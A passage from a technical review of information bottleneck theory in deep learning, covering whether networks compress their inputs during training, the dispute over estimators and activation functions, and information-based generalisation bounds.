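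Binning and noise destroy mutual information's invariance to invertible transformations, which is partly why they produce interesting results. With noise added to the activations, a representation whose classes form tight, distant clusters shares little information with the input and much with the label, while one that scatters the classes does not. Amjad and Geiger concluded that networks trained with bottleneck-inspired penalties must perform well because of such modifications, such as adding noise and replacing the objective with bounds, and not because of the bottleneck principle itself.

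Goldfeld and colleagues found that, in their noisy networks, information about the input fell when the activations of inputs from the same class clustered together, and binned entropy followed the same trend. In deterministic networks, the true information cannot fall, but binned entropy still tracks this clustering. A correlation between binned information and test error may therefore be a correlation between test error and clustering, measured at a scale set by the bin width.

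## Whether networks compress their inputs during training

Binned and noisy estimates of input information change during training because activations cluster as a network learns. In 2017 two researchers reported that such estimates rise briefly and then fall for most of training, and they proposed that the fall explains why deep networks generalise. Others have since disputed whether the fall is common, what causes it, and whether it affects test error.

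### The information plane

The information plane is a graph with a layer's input information, I(X;Z), on the horizontal axis and its label information, I(Y;Z), on the vertical axis. Each layer contributes one point per epoch, so it traces a curve during training. A layer moves up as it gains label information and left as it compresses its input. In the eight-input example, the identity encoder lies at (3, 1), the within-class-pair encoder at (2, 1) and the label encoder at (1, 1), so a layer that passed through these three encoders in turn would move left along the top edge.

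In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew such curves for a small artificial task. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits and belonged to one of two classes. The network had five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and its activation function, tanh, mapped each weighted sum to a value between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the activations into 30 equal bins, computed both information values from the binned activations, and repeated the training from 50 random initialisations.

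The curves showed a short fitting phase, in which input and label information both rose, and a much longer compression phase, in which input information fell while the layers kept their label information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the compression phase explains why deep networks generalise well. In their own experiments, however, networks trained on only 5% of the patterns (about 200) lost label information as they compressed.

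Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also proposed that stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. It updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time, so each update has an average direction and some random scatter. Early in training, the average dominates and the weights drift towards lower error. Later, the scatter dominates and the weights wander at random among settings with small training error. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering maximises H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the input that remains given the layer. Because I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) and H(X) is fixed, I(X;Z) would then fall.

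### How saturation produces a fall

Changing the activation function removed the second phase, compression. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the original curves with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. They binned the ReLU activations into 100 equal intervals covering every value reached during training. Information about the input then rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, yet the network generalised well. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, where information was measured with a kernel density estimator. In the ReLU network, only the last layer, which used sigmoid neurons, compressed.

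To find the reason, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to one hidden neuron. Its input X is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is tanh(wX), where w is the weight. They sorted the output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The mutual information between X and the binned output can then be calculated exactly from the Gaussian distribution.

| Weight w | Where the activations fall | Binned input information |
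|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% in the two bins next to zero | 1.7 bits |
| 1 | spread almost evenly over all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% in the two outermost bins | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% in the two outermost bins | 1.2 bits |

Networks usually start with small weights, which grow during training, so a tanh neuron corresponds to lower rows of the table as training proceeds. Its binned information first rises and then falls towards 1 bit, while its true input information is infinite in every row. The fall begins when the neuron saturates, meaning that most inputs push its output close to −1 or 1 and so into the outermost bins.

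A ReLU neuron saturates only on one side. It maps the negative half of the inputs to zero whatever the weight, while the positive half spreads over more bins as the weight grows. With narrow bins of fixed width, each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit to the estimated mutual information, which does not fall again as the weight keeps growing. Saturation also offers a simpler explanation of why training slows during the compression phase, because saturated neurons pass back very small gradients.

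Lorenzen and colleagues recount that a response to this criticism on OpenReview, a site for public peer review, said Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". That objection would be decisive if the result depended on a crude estimator. Saxe and colleagues reply that the choice of estimator is separate from the decision to assume bins or noise that the network doesn't contain, and they tested this with networks for which no estimation is necessary.

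### Linear networks and full-batch training

In a linear network, each neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, so Gaussian inputs produce Gaussian activations. If the analysis adds Gaussian noise to a layer, the information the layer carries about the input has an exact formula. For one neuron with weight w, input variance 1 and noise variance 1, it is ½ log₂(1 + w²) bits. This is 0.5 bits at w = 1 and 3.3 bits at w = 10, and it increases without limit as w grows.

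Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing random inputs through a fixed linear "teacher" network and adding noise, then trained a second linear network to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The second network's information about its inputs did not fall during training. Because this result is exact, more accurate estimation would not have revealed a compression phase in that setting. The result does not show that linear networks never compress, because all inputs had the same variance and no direction mattered more than another.

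In a further experiment, 30 of the network's 100 inputs affected the teacher's output and the other 70 were pure noise. Information about the input as a whole still showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while information about the relevant inputs was still increasing, so fitting and forgetting took place together. A network can therefore discard irrelevant detail without moving left in the information plane.

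Saxe and colleagues tested whether random scatter in the gradient updates causes compression by also training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from the whole dataset and so has no such scatter. Tanh networks compressed under both stochastic and full-batch training, while ReLU networks compressed under neither. The shift from drift to scatter in the gradients also appeared in networks that never compressed. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because random wandering spreads the weights across possible training runs, whereas H(X|Z) measures uncertainty about the input in one trained network. A wider spread of weights doesn't imply greater uncertainty about the input.

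### Adaptive bins, quantised networks and binary networks

Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks on the same 12-digit task and measured them with bins and noise that adapt to each layer's activations. Among 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their random initial weights, some compressed, some only gained information and some barely changed. Compression sometimes came before fitting. Averaged over all 50 networks, information stayed almost constant. Networks using ELU, Swish or a centred version of softplus, which also have no upper limit, did compress on average, but less than tanh networks.

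Penalising large weights made the ReLU networks compress their inputs late in training, and their test accuracy kept improving past the point where unpenalised networks would have started to overfit. These results count against the suggestion in *Conjugate Learning Theory* that compression may be an artefact of activation functions such as tanh. Tanh's saturation at both ends can produce measured compression, but it is not the only cause.

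Lorenzen and colleagues trained quantised tanh and ReLU networks, whose information about the input they could compute exactly, on the 12-digit task at several levels of precision. Only the tanh networks compressed in their hidden layers, which matches the contrast Saxe and colleagues found with binned estimates. On MNIST, a ReLU network with 8-bit activations compressed slightly.

Nothnagel and Geiger defined a compression factor for their binary networks as the fall from a layer's highest input information to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. A layer that went from 8 bits to 6 would have a factor of 25%. Most experiments reached at least 25% after 3,000 epochs. In one network trained on MNIST, a layer ended slightly above log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, so its codes had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

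Yet these networks did not reproduce the two phases. In Nothnagel and Geiger's plotted runs, input information was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that small random weights already produce random patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, whereas in a tanh network they produce small activations that fall into few bins, as in the first row of the table above. The rise in the original curves may therefore depend on the measurement as much as the fall does. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which reached only mediocre accuracy, reversed the order, losing input information quickly at the start and gaining label information more slowly.

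### Clustering of activations from the same class

Goldfeld and colleagues also trained their noisy networks on the 12-digit task. The tanh version reached 97% test accuracy and compressed its inputs. Its fifth layer had three neurons, so they could plot every activation vector as a point in a cube. Information rose until about epoch 28, while the points were spreading out, and started to drop around epoch 80, when they began to cluster. Saturation then pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube, and the information fell further.

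To test whether clustering caused the compression, Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of unit length. Most neurons then did not saturate, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. In a linear version of the network, the points clustered and information fell without saturation, because successive layers projected the 12-dimensional inputs onto fewer and fewer dimensions. ReLU networks hardly compressed, because the ReLU gathers negative sums at zero while the positive activations keep moving apart, and the two effects roughly cancel.

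The same clustering occurs in ordinary networks without noise, even where a whole-layer estimate stays at its maximum. In Goldfeld and colleagues' convolutional network for MNIST, the binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer fell gradually. Distances between activation vectors gave clearer evidence of clustering. After one epoch, images of the same digit were closer together than images of different digits in the last two layers, while the two convolutional layers before them separated the classes little better than the raw pixels.

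Geiger's literature review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), similarly concludes that the compression visible in information planes is often geometric, meaning that points move closer together, and need not involve any loss of information. On this reading, the original curves showed a real effect that was mislabelled as information loss. Whether geometric compression occurs depends on the activation function, the regularisation and the layer, so the claim that "networks compress" is too general even in this sense.

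### Measurements on larger networks

Evidence from image classifiers of more realistic size mostly favours compression late in training. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) trains decoders to recover the input image from a layer's activations, instead of binning the activations, and finds compression in a convolutional network with ReLU-type activations. A decoder may fail because it is too weak, not because the layer has lost the information, and the same problem affects the critic in a neural estimator. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) followed two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet10, through 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. The estimated entropy of their layers rose and then fell, while information about the labels kept increasing. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites another analysis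 of VGG16 that found a fitting phase followed by compression, and an earlier estimator that did not work on networks this wide.

Butakov and colleagues applied their lossy-compression method to a convolutional network close to practical scale. When such estimates fall, the leading directions of variation in a layer have become less informative about the leading directions in the image. Clustering would also cause this fall.

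### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

If compression were the reason for generalisation, the two should appear together. Saxe and colleagues found all four combinations.

| Network | Input information during training | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 12-digit task | rises, then falls | good |
| Tanh, same task with 30% of the data | rises, then falls | modest overfitting |
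| ReLU, 12-digit task | rises throughout | good |
| Linear, 100 examples for 100 inputs | no compression | severe overfitting |

Linear networks also generalised acceptably in a setting less prone to overfitting, with almost the same movement along the horizontal axis. Results from Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks also suggest that compression need not accompany good generalisation. In the unpenalised tanh network, test loss started to rise at about epoch 3,200 while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. The penalised network did not compress, showed no such rise in test loss, and reached 98% accuracy, compared with 97% for the unpenalised network. Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and compression in the hidden layers of their ReLU networks, but did find one in the final layer, whose activations are the class probabilities. This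 is unsurprising because an accurate and confident classifier has to send all inputs of a class to nearly the same output.

An invertible network is a stricter test because its design prevents it from losing information. Jacobsen and colleagues built one for image classification, called i-RevNet, in 2018. Each step splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of trained layers. Anyone who has the output can compute F(b) from b and subtract it to recover a. If a = 5, b = 2 and F(2) = 7, the output is (2, 12), and 12 − 7 gives back 5. This works for any F, even one that discards most of its input. Only the final step, from the last hidden layer to the class scores, is irreversible.

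Jacobsen and colleagues presented the i-RevNet, whose hidden layers are invertible, as a refutation of the bottleneck account, because it classifies well without discarding information before its final step. The reply in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* is that a reversible network may progressively separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones, so that the final step can drop the irrelevant parts. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that hidden layers compress. Any accurate classifier compresses at its output, which can carry at most 3.3 bits for ten classes, so compression there cannot explain why some accurate networks generalise better than others. An i-RevNet could also move images of the same class very close together while keeping them distinct, in which case binned information would fall while the true information stayed the same.

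These cases show that compression in the hidden layers is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The two could still be correlated, and the way to find out is to compare many trained networks.

### Neural collapse and delayed generalisation

Recent work has looked for a common cause by studying grokking, in which a network reaches perfect training accuracy early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Neural collapse is another late effect, in which the activations of all training examples in a class converge towards a single point. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) connects both to the compression phase through the within-class variance V. This is the average squared distance of an activation vector from the mean of its class, with all vectors scaled so that the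 longest has length 1.

They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the scaled activations and prove that

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats.

Tightly clustered classes therefore have little superfluous information. If V = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 1 nat. With σ = 0.01 it is 100 nats, which is too loose to be useful, so the bound constrains the network only when the clusters are small compared with the noise. The bound expresses Goldfeld and colleagues' observation about clustering as a formula, and it also depends on a noise level that the researcher chooses.

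Their theory also bounds the number of training steps needed. For certain networks trained by gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the number of steps that guarantees a small training loss grows as 1/η, while the number that guarantees a small within-class variance on the training set grows as 1/(λη). Dividing the weight decay by ten therefore multiplies the second number by ten and leaves the first unchanged. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the theorem allows a long delay between the two effects but doesn't prove that one must occur.

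Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer ReLU network whose initial weights were eight times the usual size, which is known to induce grokking on MNIST. After 100,000 steps it had 100% training accuracy and 88% test accuracy. Within-class variance fell when test accuracy improved, long after the network had fitted its training set, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Estimated superfluous information also fell, although it fell slightly later than the variance under the two strongest weight-decay settings. The information estimates came from Butakov and colleagues' method with every variable reduced to four numbers, and some were negative, which true mutual information cannot be. Sakamoto and Sato therefore repeated the measurement with a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence and saw the same pattern, so the downward trend is credible, but the estimated values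 in nats are not.

Two changes can coincide and respond to the same setting without one causing the other. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found that networks generalised equally well whether they were pushed towards neural collapse or prevented from collapsing. Networks steered away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, generalised late, even on tasks that normally show no grokking. They also proved that collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which would explain why the two tend to appear together.

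This weakens the case for compression as the mechanism, since Sakamoto and Sato's bound depends on tight clustering to be small. But the bound is only an upper bound, so a network without neural collapse may have a large V and still hold little superfluous information.

### A bottleneck defined by synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond to the missing ReLU compression by changing the quantity. Their replacement relies on synergy, the information that several features provide together but not separately. For N input features they define it as

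Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Y) + I(Xⁱ;Y)],

where Xⁱ is feature i and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits. If Y is 1 exactly when the bits differ, neither bit alone reveals anything, both together reveal 1 bit, and the synergy is 1. If Y copies the first bit, the sum in brackets is 1 for each feature, and the synergy is 0.

Their generalised objective keeps a prediction term, I(Z;Y), where Z is now the network's output, and subtracts a new complexity term:

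(1/2βN) Σᵢ [I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q)].

Q stands for pairs of output and label drawn with weights P(Z,Y)/(P(Z)P(Y)). These weights favour pairs that occur together more often than chance, which are usually the correct predictions. The term is large when single features, or all features but one, are enough to determine the output. In the two-bit example with perfect predictions and β = 1, it is 0 when Y depends on whether the bits differ and half a bit when Y copies the first bit.

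This complexity term does not involve any hidden layer. A leftward movement in the new plane means that the output depends less on features that suffice by themselves, which is different from a layer losing information about its input. Westphal and colleagues prove that, with perfect training accuracy, the new objective is at least as large as the standard one, and they infer that optimising the standard objective also optimises theirs. However, the inequality only guarantees that raising the standard objective raises a lower bound on the new one, which may vary independently above that bound.

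With binned estimates, the standard measure showed compression only for tanh, as Saxe and colleagues had found, while the new measure showed it for all five activation functions. These were tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and Swish. The new measure also fell when small networks learned addition, multiplication and three polynomials, and in residual networks (ResNets, whose layers add their output to their input) of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. Westphal and colleagues rescaled each plotted quantity to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show that the measure fell, but not by how much.

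#### Synergy and the generalisation gap

Westphal and colleagues argue that synergy helps generalisation because, of two functions with the same total information about an input and some noise, the more synergistic one has less information about each taken alone. To test this, they trained ResNets of eight depths on CIFAR-10 with random crops and mirror images. For each of these "teachers", they trained a "student" of the same design to predict the teacher's outputs on the altered images from the original images alone. They used the student's final loss, divided by the entropy of the teacher's outputs, to measure the share of the output that depends on image and alteration jointly. Networks with a larger share tended to have a smaller generalisation gap (r = −0.79).

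The reported p-value is below 0.001, but eight independent points with this correlation would give about 0.02, so the reported value must come from several runs per depth. Only depth varied between the designs, and the measure has a plausible confound, because the student's loss includes the teacher's uncertainty about each image as well as the effect of the alterations. A shallow ResNet fits its training set less closely, which tends to make it less confident and its gap smaller, and that alone could produce a negative correlation. The share is also not the complexity term of the generalised objective, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether a fall in that term predicts a smaller gap.

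#### Training under attack

Westphal and colleagues also trained tanh networks on both clean MNIST images and images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Clean and attacked images each contributed half of the training loss, with ε at 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The new complexity term stayed high at ε = 1, where learning was poor, and dropped quickly where the network trained properly. The standard input information differed little across the three values of ε.

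Pixels in this experiment lie between 0 and 1, and the attack clips its results to that range. At ε = 1, every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore becomes fully black or fully white, depending on the gradient's sign, whatever its original brightness. The experiment compares networks that learned with networks trained on ruined images, and it does not relate the complexity term to robust accuracy. It shows that the term reflects failed training, but not that it predicts resistance to small perturbations.

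#### Dependence on the estimator

Westphal and colleagues kept binning because they needed estimates throughout training and cared more about trends than exact values. This choice matters for their ResNet results, for which they reduced each image to 50 numbers and used 5,000 images with 30 bins per number. With 49 of the 50 numbers in X⁻ⁱ, almost every image probably occupies its own cell. If so, the binned I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) equals the entropy of Q, and half of the complexity term would measure how varied the network's outputs are, regardless of the features.

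Repeating the experiments with two other estimators gave mixed results. With kernel density estimation, the new measure still showed compression for all five activation functions, but the standard measure no longer showed it, even for tanh. With a method that assumes Gaussian dependence after transforming each variable, both measures often showed compression, and the new one frequently rose again later in training. Neither estimator produced interpretable curves for the ResNets. Westphal and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify news headlines. The Gaussian method failed there too, but kernel density estimation showed slow compression under both measures when they first trained the model on random labels.

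## Generalisation bounds that use the information in a representation

Some networks compress without generalising, and vice versa. This leaves open whether low information in a representation guarantees a small generalisation gap. In the bounds that follow, n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability, over the choice of those examples, that the bound fails. If the loss is the error rate, the gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out and is called vacuous.

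### Counting cells

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby took the first step in 2010 with a theorem about measuring information, not about errors. It applies when the input, the label and the representation each take finitely many values. As Tishby and Zaslavsky state it,

I(Y;Z) ≤ Î(Y;Z) + O(K|Y|/√n),

where Î(Y;Z) is the label information measured on the training set, K is the number of values that Z can take, |Y| is the number of classes, and O hides a constant factor. The number of possible inputs does not appear, which suggests that a representation with few values is easy to learn from even when the inputs are images.

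Tishby and Zaslavsky then replaced K with the effective number of cells, 2^I(X;Z), so the bound depends on the input information. Their conclusion that compression is necessary for generalisation concerns the worst case the theorem allows.

The hidden constant also brings the inputs back. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, restate another theorem from the 2010 work, in which the error of the measured label information is at most about

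C √(log(1/δ) I(X;Z)) · log n/√n,

and C is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest input. On the 12-digit task with its 4,096 equally likely inputs, C is above 4,096. Ignoring the logarithms, n must exceed about C², or 17 million, before the limit falls to 1 bit for a representation with 1 bit of input information. By then each input has appeared in the training set about 4,000 times, and no new inputs remain to generalise to. Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega bounded a loss instead of the label information in 2018, but Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that their bound, too, needs n to be much larger than the square of the number of possible inputs.

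Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed a bound on the gap itself in a 2019 manuscript. Kawaguchi and colleagues give it as

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n).

It is based on counting classifiers. If Z takes K values and there are two classes, a classifier that sees only Z picks a class for each value, so there are 2^K possible classifiers. For one classifier chosen in advance, the probability that its gap exceeds ε is at most exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Summing this bound over all 2^K classifiers shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) for whichever one training selects. The conjecture replaces K with 2^I(X;Z).

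With n = 50,000, and ignoring the δ term, the conjectured bound is 0.10 for 10 bits of input information, 0.57 for 15 bits and a vacuous 3.2 for 20 bits. Each extra bit multiplies the bound by √2, so a bound of 0.1 at 20 bits would require about 52 million examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the proof as incomplete, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) still listed the manuscript as unpublished two years later.

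### An encoder that memorises its training set

The count of classifiers is valid only if the encoder does not depend on the training examples, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues built a counterexample in which it does. Like the memoriser in the eight-input example, their encoder outputs the correct label for each training input and an arbitrary value for every other input. On a training set with two balanced classes, it has 1 bit of input information and 1 bit of label information, so it solves the bottleneck problem perfectly on that set.

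For example, suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, split evenly between classes 0 and 1, and 1,000 training examples. The encoder outputs 1 for the roughly 500 training inputs in class 1 and 0 for everything else, and the classifier predicts the class that the encoder outputs. The training error is zero, but on new inputs the network almost always predicts class 0, so its error is about 50%. The true input information is only 0.006 bits, because the encoder's output Z is nearly always 0. With δ = 0.05, the conjectured bound on the generalisation gap is 0.05, while the actual gap is about 0.5.

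Since Z has two values, only four classifiers can be built on this encoder. The argument is based on counting those four, without counting the possible encoders. Training chose this encoder after seeing the labels, from a collection in which nearly every training set has its own encoder. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that limits on the entropy of learned features cannot guarantee generalisation without a further constraint on the encoder. They suggest learning the compressed features without labels, since their counterexample depends on the encoder having access to the labels.

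### Two bits can fill 40,000 cells

Replacing K with 2^I(X;Z) can make the bound fail even when the encoder is fixed. Suppose that one code has probability 90%, that 40,000 rare codes share the other 10% equally, and that each rare code has a fixed label chosen by a coin flip. The entropy of Z is 2 bits, so this substitution gives four effective cells. A learner can only remember the labels of the rare codes it has seen and guess the others. After 20,000 examples it has seen about 5% of the rare codes, and its generalisation gap is about 4.8 percentage points, but the conjectured bound with δ = 0.05 is 1.4 points. Getting the gap below 1 point takes about 640,000 examples.

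Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues worked out what low entropy does guarantee. By Markov's inequality, a variable with H bits of entropy has all but a share ε of its probability on at most 2^(H/ε) values. For 2 bits and ε = 0.1 that is about a million values instead of four. Their theorem for a fixed encoder and two classes says that the gap is below ε with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

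At H = 2 and ε = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is 2^120, far larger than any dataset. A better proof could not remove the 1/ε from the exponent, because they also constructed distributions that nobody can learn to error ε with fewer than about 2^((H−1)/ε) examples.

The usual defence of the 2^H rule treats an input as a long sequence of similar parts, such as the patches of an image. If the sequence is long enough, almost all the probability lies on about 2^H roughly equally likely sequences. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues answer that this holds only as the length goes to infinity, when H also goes to infinity and the bound becomes useless. When they hold H fixed and divide the input into more and more independent parts, the Markov limit barely improves for small ε.

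### Two theorems for trained encoders

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved one theorem for encoders that do not depend on the training set and another for encoders that do. Both assume that the loss has an upper limit and that inputs and encoders come from finite sets, as they do on a digital computer. For a fixed encoder, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ c₁ √((I(X;Z|Y) ln 2 + c₂) / n) + c₃/√n,

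where c₁, c₂ and c₃ grow at most logarithmically as n increases for a given data distribution. Compared with the conjecture, the information is no longer in an exponent, and superfluous information, which is zero for an ideal representation, takes the place of input information.

The proof separates out a typical set, a collection of representation values that together have almost all the probability. Values outside it occur with a probability of order 1/√n, so they add at most that much to the gap. Inside the typical set, the gap comes from the difference between how often each value occurs in the training set and how often it occurs in general. A concentration inequality for such counts limits this part to order √(ln|T| / n), where |T| is the size of the typical set. |T| is at most about 2^I(X;Z|Y) times a constant factor, so ln|T| is at most linear in the superfluous information.

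For an encoder learned from the training set S, the leading term becomes

c₁ √(((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S)) ln 2 + c₂) / n).

To prove this, Kawaguchi and colleagues collect a set of about 2^I(encoder;S) encoders that includes the trained one with high probability. They apply the first theorem to each encoder and divide the permitted failure probability δ among them. The fixed-encoder bound depends on ln(1/δ), so dividing δ among 2^b encoders adds only b ln 2 under the square root. This is why the bound adds bits of encoder information to bits of superfluous information. However, superfluous information is measured for the one encoder that training produced, while encoder information is an average over all the training sets that might have occurred.

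The added term accounts for the memorising encoder. In the example with a million inputs, the encoder reveals which 500 of the 500,000 inputs in class 1 were in the training set. That takes about 5,700 bits, although the encoder's superfluous information is only 0.006 bits. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, the leading term is √(5,700 × 0.69 / 1,000), or about 2. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be for a network with a generalisation gap of 50 points.

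The theorem holds for every layer, so the smallest of the resulting bounds applies. At the input the encoder does nothing and has no encoder information, but the superfluous information is everything that the image contains besides its class. Moving to later layers of a deterministic network can only lower the superfluous information and raise the encoder information. At the output the encoder is the whole network, and the superfluous information drops out of the bound altogether:

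gap ≤ M √((I(encoder;S) ln 2 + c) / 2n),

where M is the largest possible loss and c another slowly growing term. The bottleneck therefore helps only if some layer in between has a smaller sum than either end.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also extended both theorems to continuous activations, for which the information is often infinite. The researcher sorts the activations into bins, computes the information from the bins, and adds 2C to the bound, where C is the largest change in loss that the binning can cause. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the activations, bins of radius ε/(L√n) give C = ε/√n. With n = 50,000, L = 10 and ε = 1, the bins have a radius of 0.00045 and add 0.009 to the bound. Wider bins reduce the information but increase the added term, so choosing a coarse bin width can't make the bound arbitrarily small. This removes much of the arbitrariness of binned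 estimates, but only if L is known.

Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the generalisation gap can be small even when the information in the representation is not controlled. A simple classifier on top of a rich representation can also have a small gap, and the theorems do not account for what the later layers can compute.

### What the constants contain

Replacing 2^I with I improves the bound greatly when n is large, but for the values of n used in practice, much depends on the constants. Suppose that a fixed encoder produces K equally likely codes and that a coin flip assigns each code to one of two classes. A learner remembers the class of every code in its training set and guesses for the rest, since no learner can do better on codes it has not seen. The table gives this learner's generalisation gap for n = 50,000. The superfluous information is one bit less than the input information,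 because the code determines the class.

| Number of codes | Input information | Conjectured bound | Leading term of the 2023 bound, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.00 |
| 32,768 | 15 bits | 0.57 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.48 |

The theorem still holds in the last two rows, so the constants must make up a factor of about 8 in one and 30 in the other. This is because the frequency of a code with probability p varies by about √(p/n) from sample to sample. Over K equally likely codes, these errors add up to √(K/n), which has the same exponential dependence as the conjecture. The total stays small only if a few codes hold most of the probability.

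Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, found the same difficulty in the proof. The constant c₁ is a sum of roughly 2^H(Z|Y) terms, where H(Z|Y) is the entropy of the representation within a class. They argue that the proof seems to keep this sum small only by assuming that the terms fall off quickly when sorted by size. If they do not, as with the equally likely codes in the table, c₁ may grow as fast as 2^H(Z|Y) and dominate the bound.

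Their objection to c₂ concerns noisy encoders. This constant contains H(Z|X,Y), the randomness of the representation for a given input, and H(encoder|S), the randomness of training. Adding the information terms gives H(Z|Y) + H(encoder), so the bound depends on entropies. An encoder that splits each class evenly between two codes has 1 bit of superfluous information. If it instead picks one of the two codes at random, the superfluous information falls to zero, but H(Z|X,Y) rises to 1 bit and the sum is unchanged. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention the dependence on H(Z|X,Y) and note that this term is zero for deterministic networks. For VIB and CEB, which compress by adding noise, the term may cancel the benefit that the theorem was meant to explain.

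Sefidgaran and colleagues also question whether encoder information stays roughly constant as n grows, since the weights can hold more information about a larger training set. For the memorising encoder, doubling the training set to 2,000 examples raises the encoder information from about 5,700 to about 10,400 bits, and the bound hardly falls.

### Describing the representations of many examples together

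Sefidgaran and colleagues propose a replacement based on the minimum description length principle, which holds that a model that explains its data in few bits should generalise. They start from an older idea of Blum and Langford, who mix the n training examples with n "ghost" examples, which exist only in the proof, so that nobody can tell which are which. If a short message describes the network's outputs on all 2n examples, the network cannot behave very differently on the training examples and the ghosts.

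The bounds of Sefidgaran and colleagues depend on the length of the message for all the examples together. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the classifier compares them with a threshold. With 1,000 training and 1,000 ghost examples in order of size, a threshold can produce only 2,001 different label sequences, so 11 bits, or 7.6 nats, identify the sequence. Their first bound, √(2R/n) for a message of R nats, is then 0.12. Describing the 2,000 labels one at a time takes 2,000 bits if the classes are balanced, and the bound is then 1.7 however large n becomes. The mutual information I(X;Z) corresponds to describing the examples one at a time, so it does not reflect the simplicity of the classifier. If the training error is zero, another of their theorems gives a bound that falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n and is about 2% here.

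Their main theorem applies the idea to representations. For C classes, and on average over training sets, it gives

gap ≤ 2 √((2D + C + 2) / n) + ε.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the representations of all 2n examples and a prior, which corresponds to the code in the message. The prior may depend on the data and the encoder, but the probability it assigns to the representations must not change when two examples of the same class swap theirs. The bound includes ε because D may be computed for a coarser version of the encoder, as long as replacing the real encoder with it changes the gap by at most ε. The coarser encoder keeps D finite for deterministic networks with continuous activations. It can also merge each tight cluster of activations into one point, which lets the bound account for the geometric compression seen during training. The bound holds for any classifier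 on top of the encoder.

The symmetry of the prior is a demanding requirement. If a deterministic encoder gives every image in a class the same code, swapping codes within the class changes nothing and D can be zero. With ten classes and n = 50,000, the bound is then 0.03. If each class is split evenly between two codes, the prior has to spread its probability over every arrangement of the two codes within each class, so D is at least 69,000 nats and the bound is at least 3.3. More data does not help, because D grows in proportion to n. For the bound to stay below 1, at most about 1% of the images in a class can have a second code. So for deterministic encoders the theorem is informative only when each class has nearly collapsed to a single point, after any merging of codes that ε allows.

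### A description length for the encoder

Encoder information is even harder to measure than input information, since it requires the distribution of trained weights over many possible training sets. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect it to something more concrete. If the encoder's weights take discrete values, as they do in a computer, then

I(encoder;S) ≤ H(encoder) ≤ H(weights) ≤ average code length of the weights.

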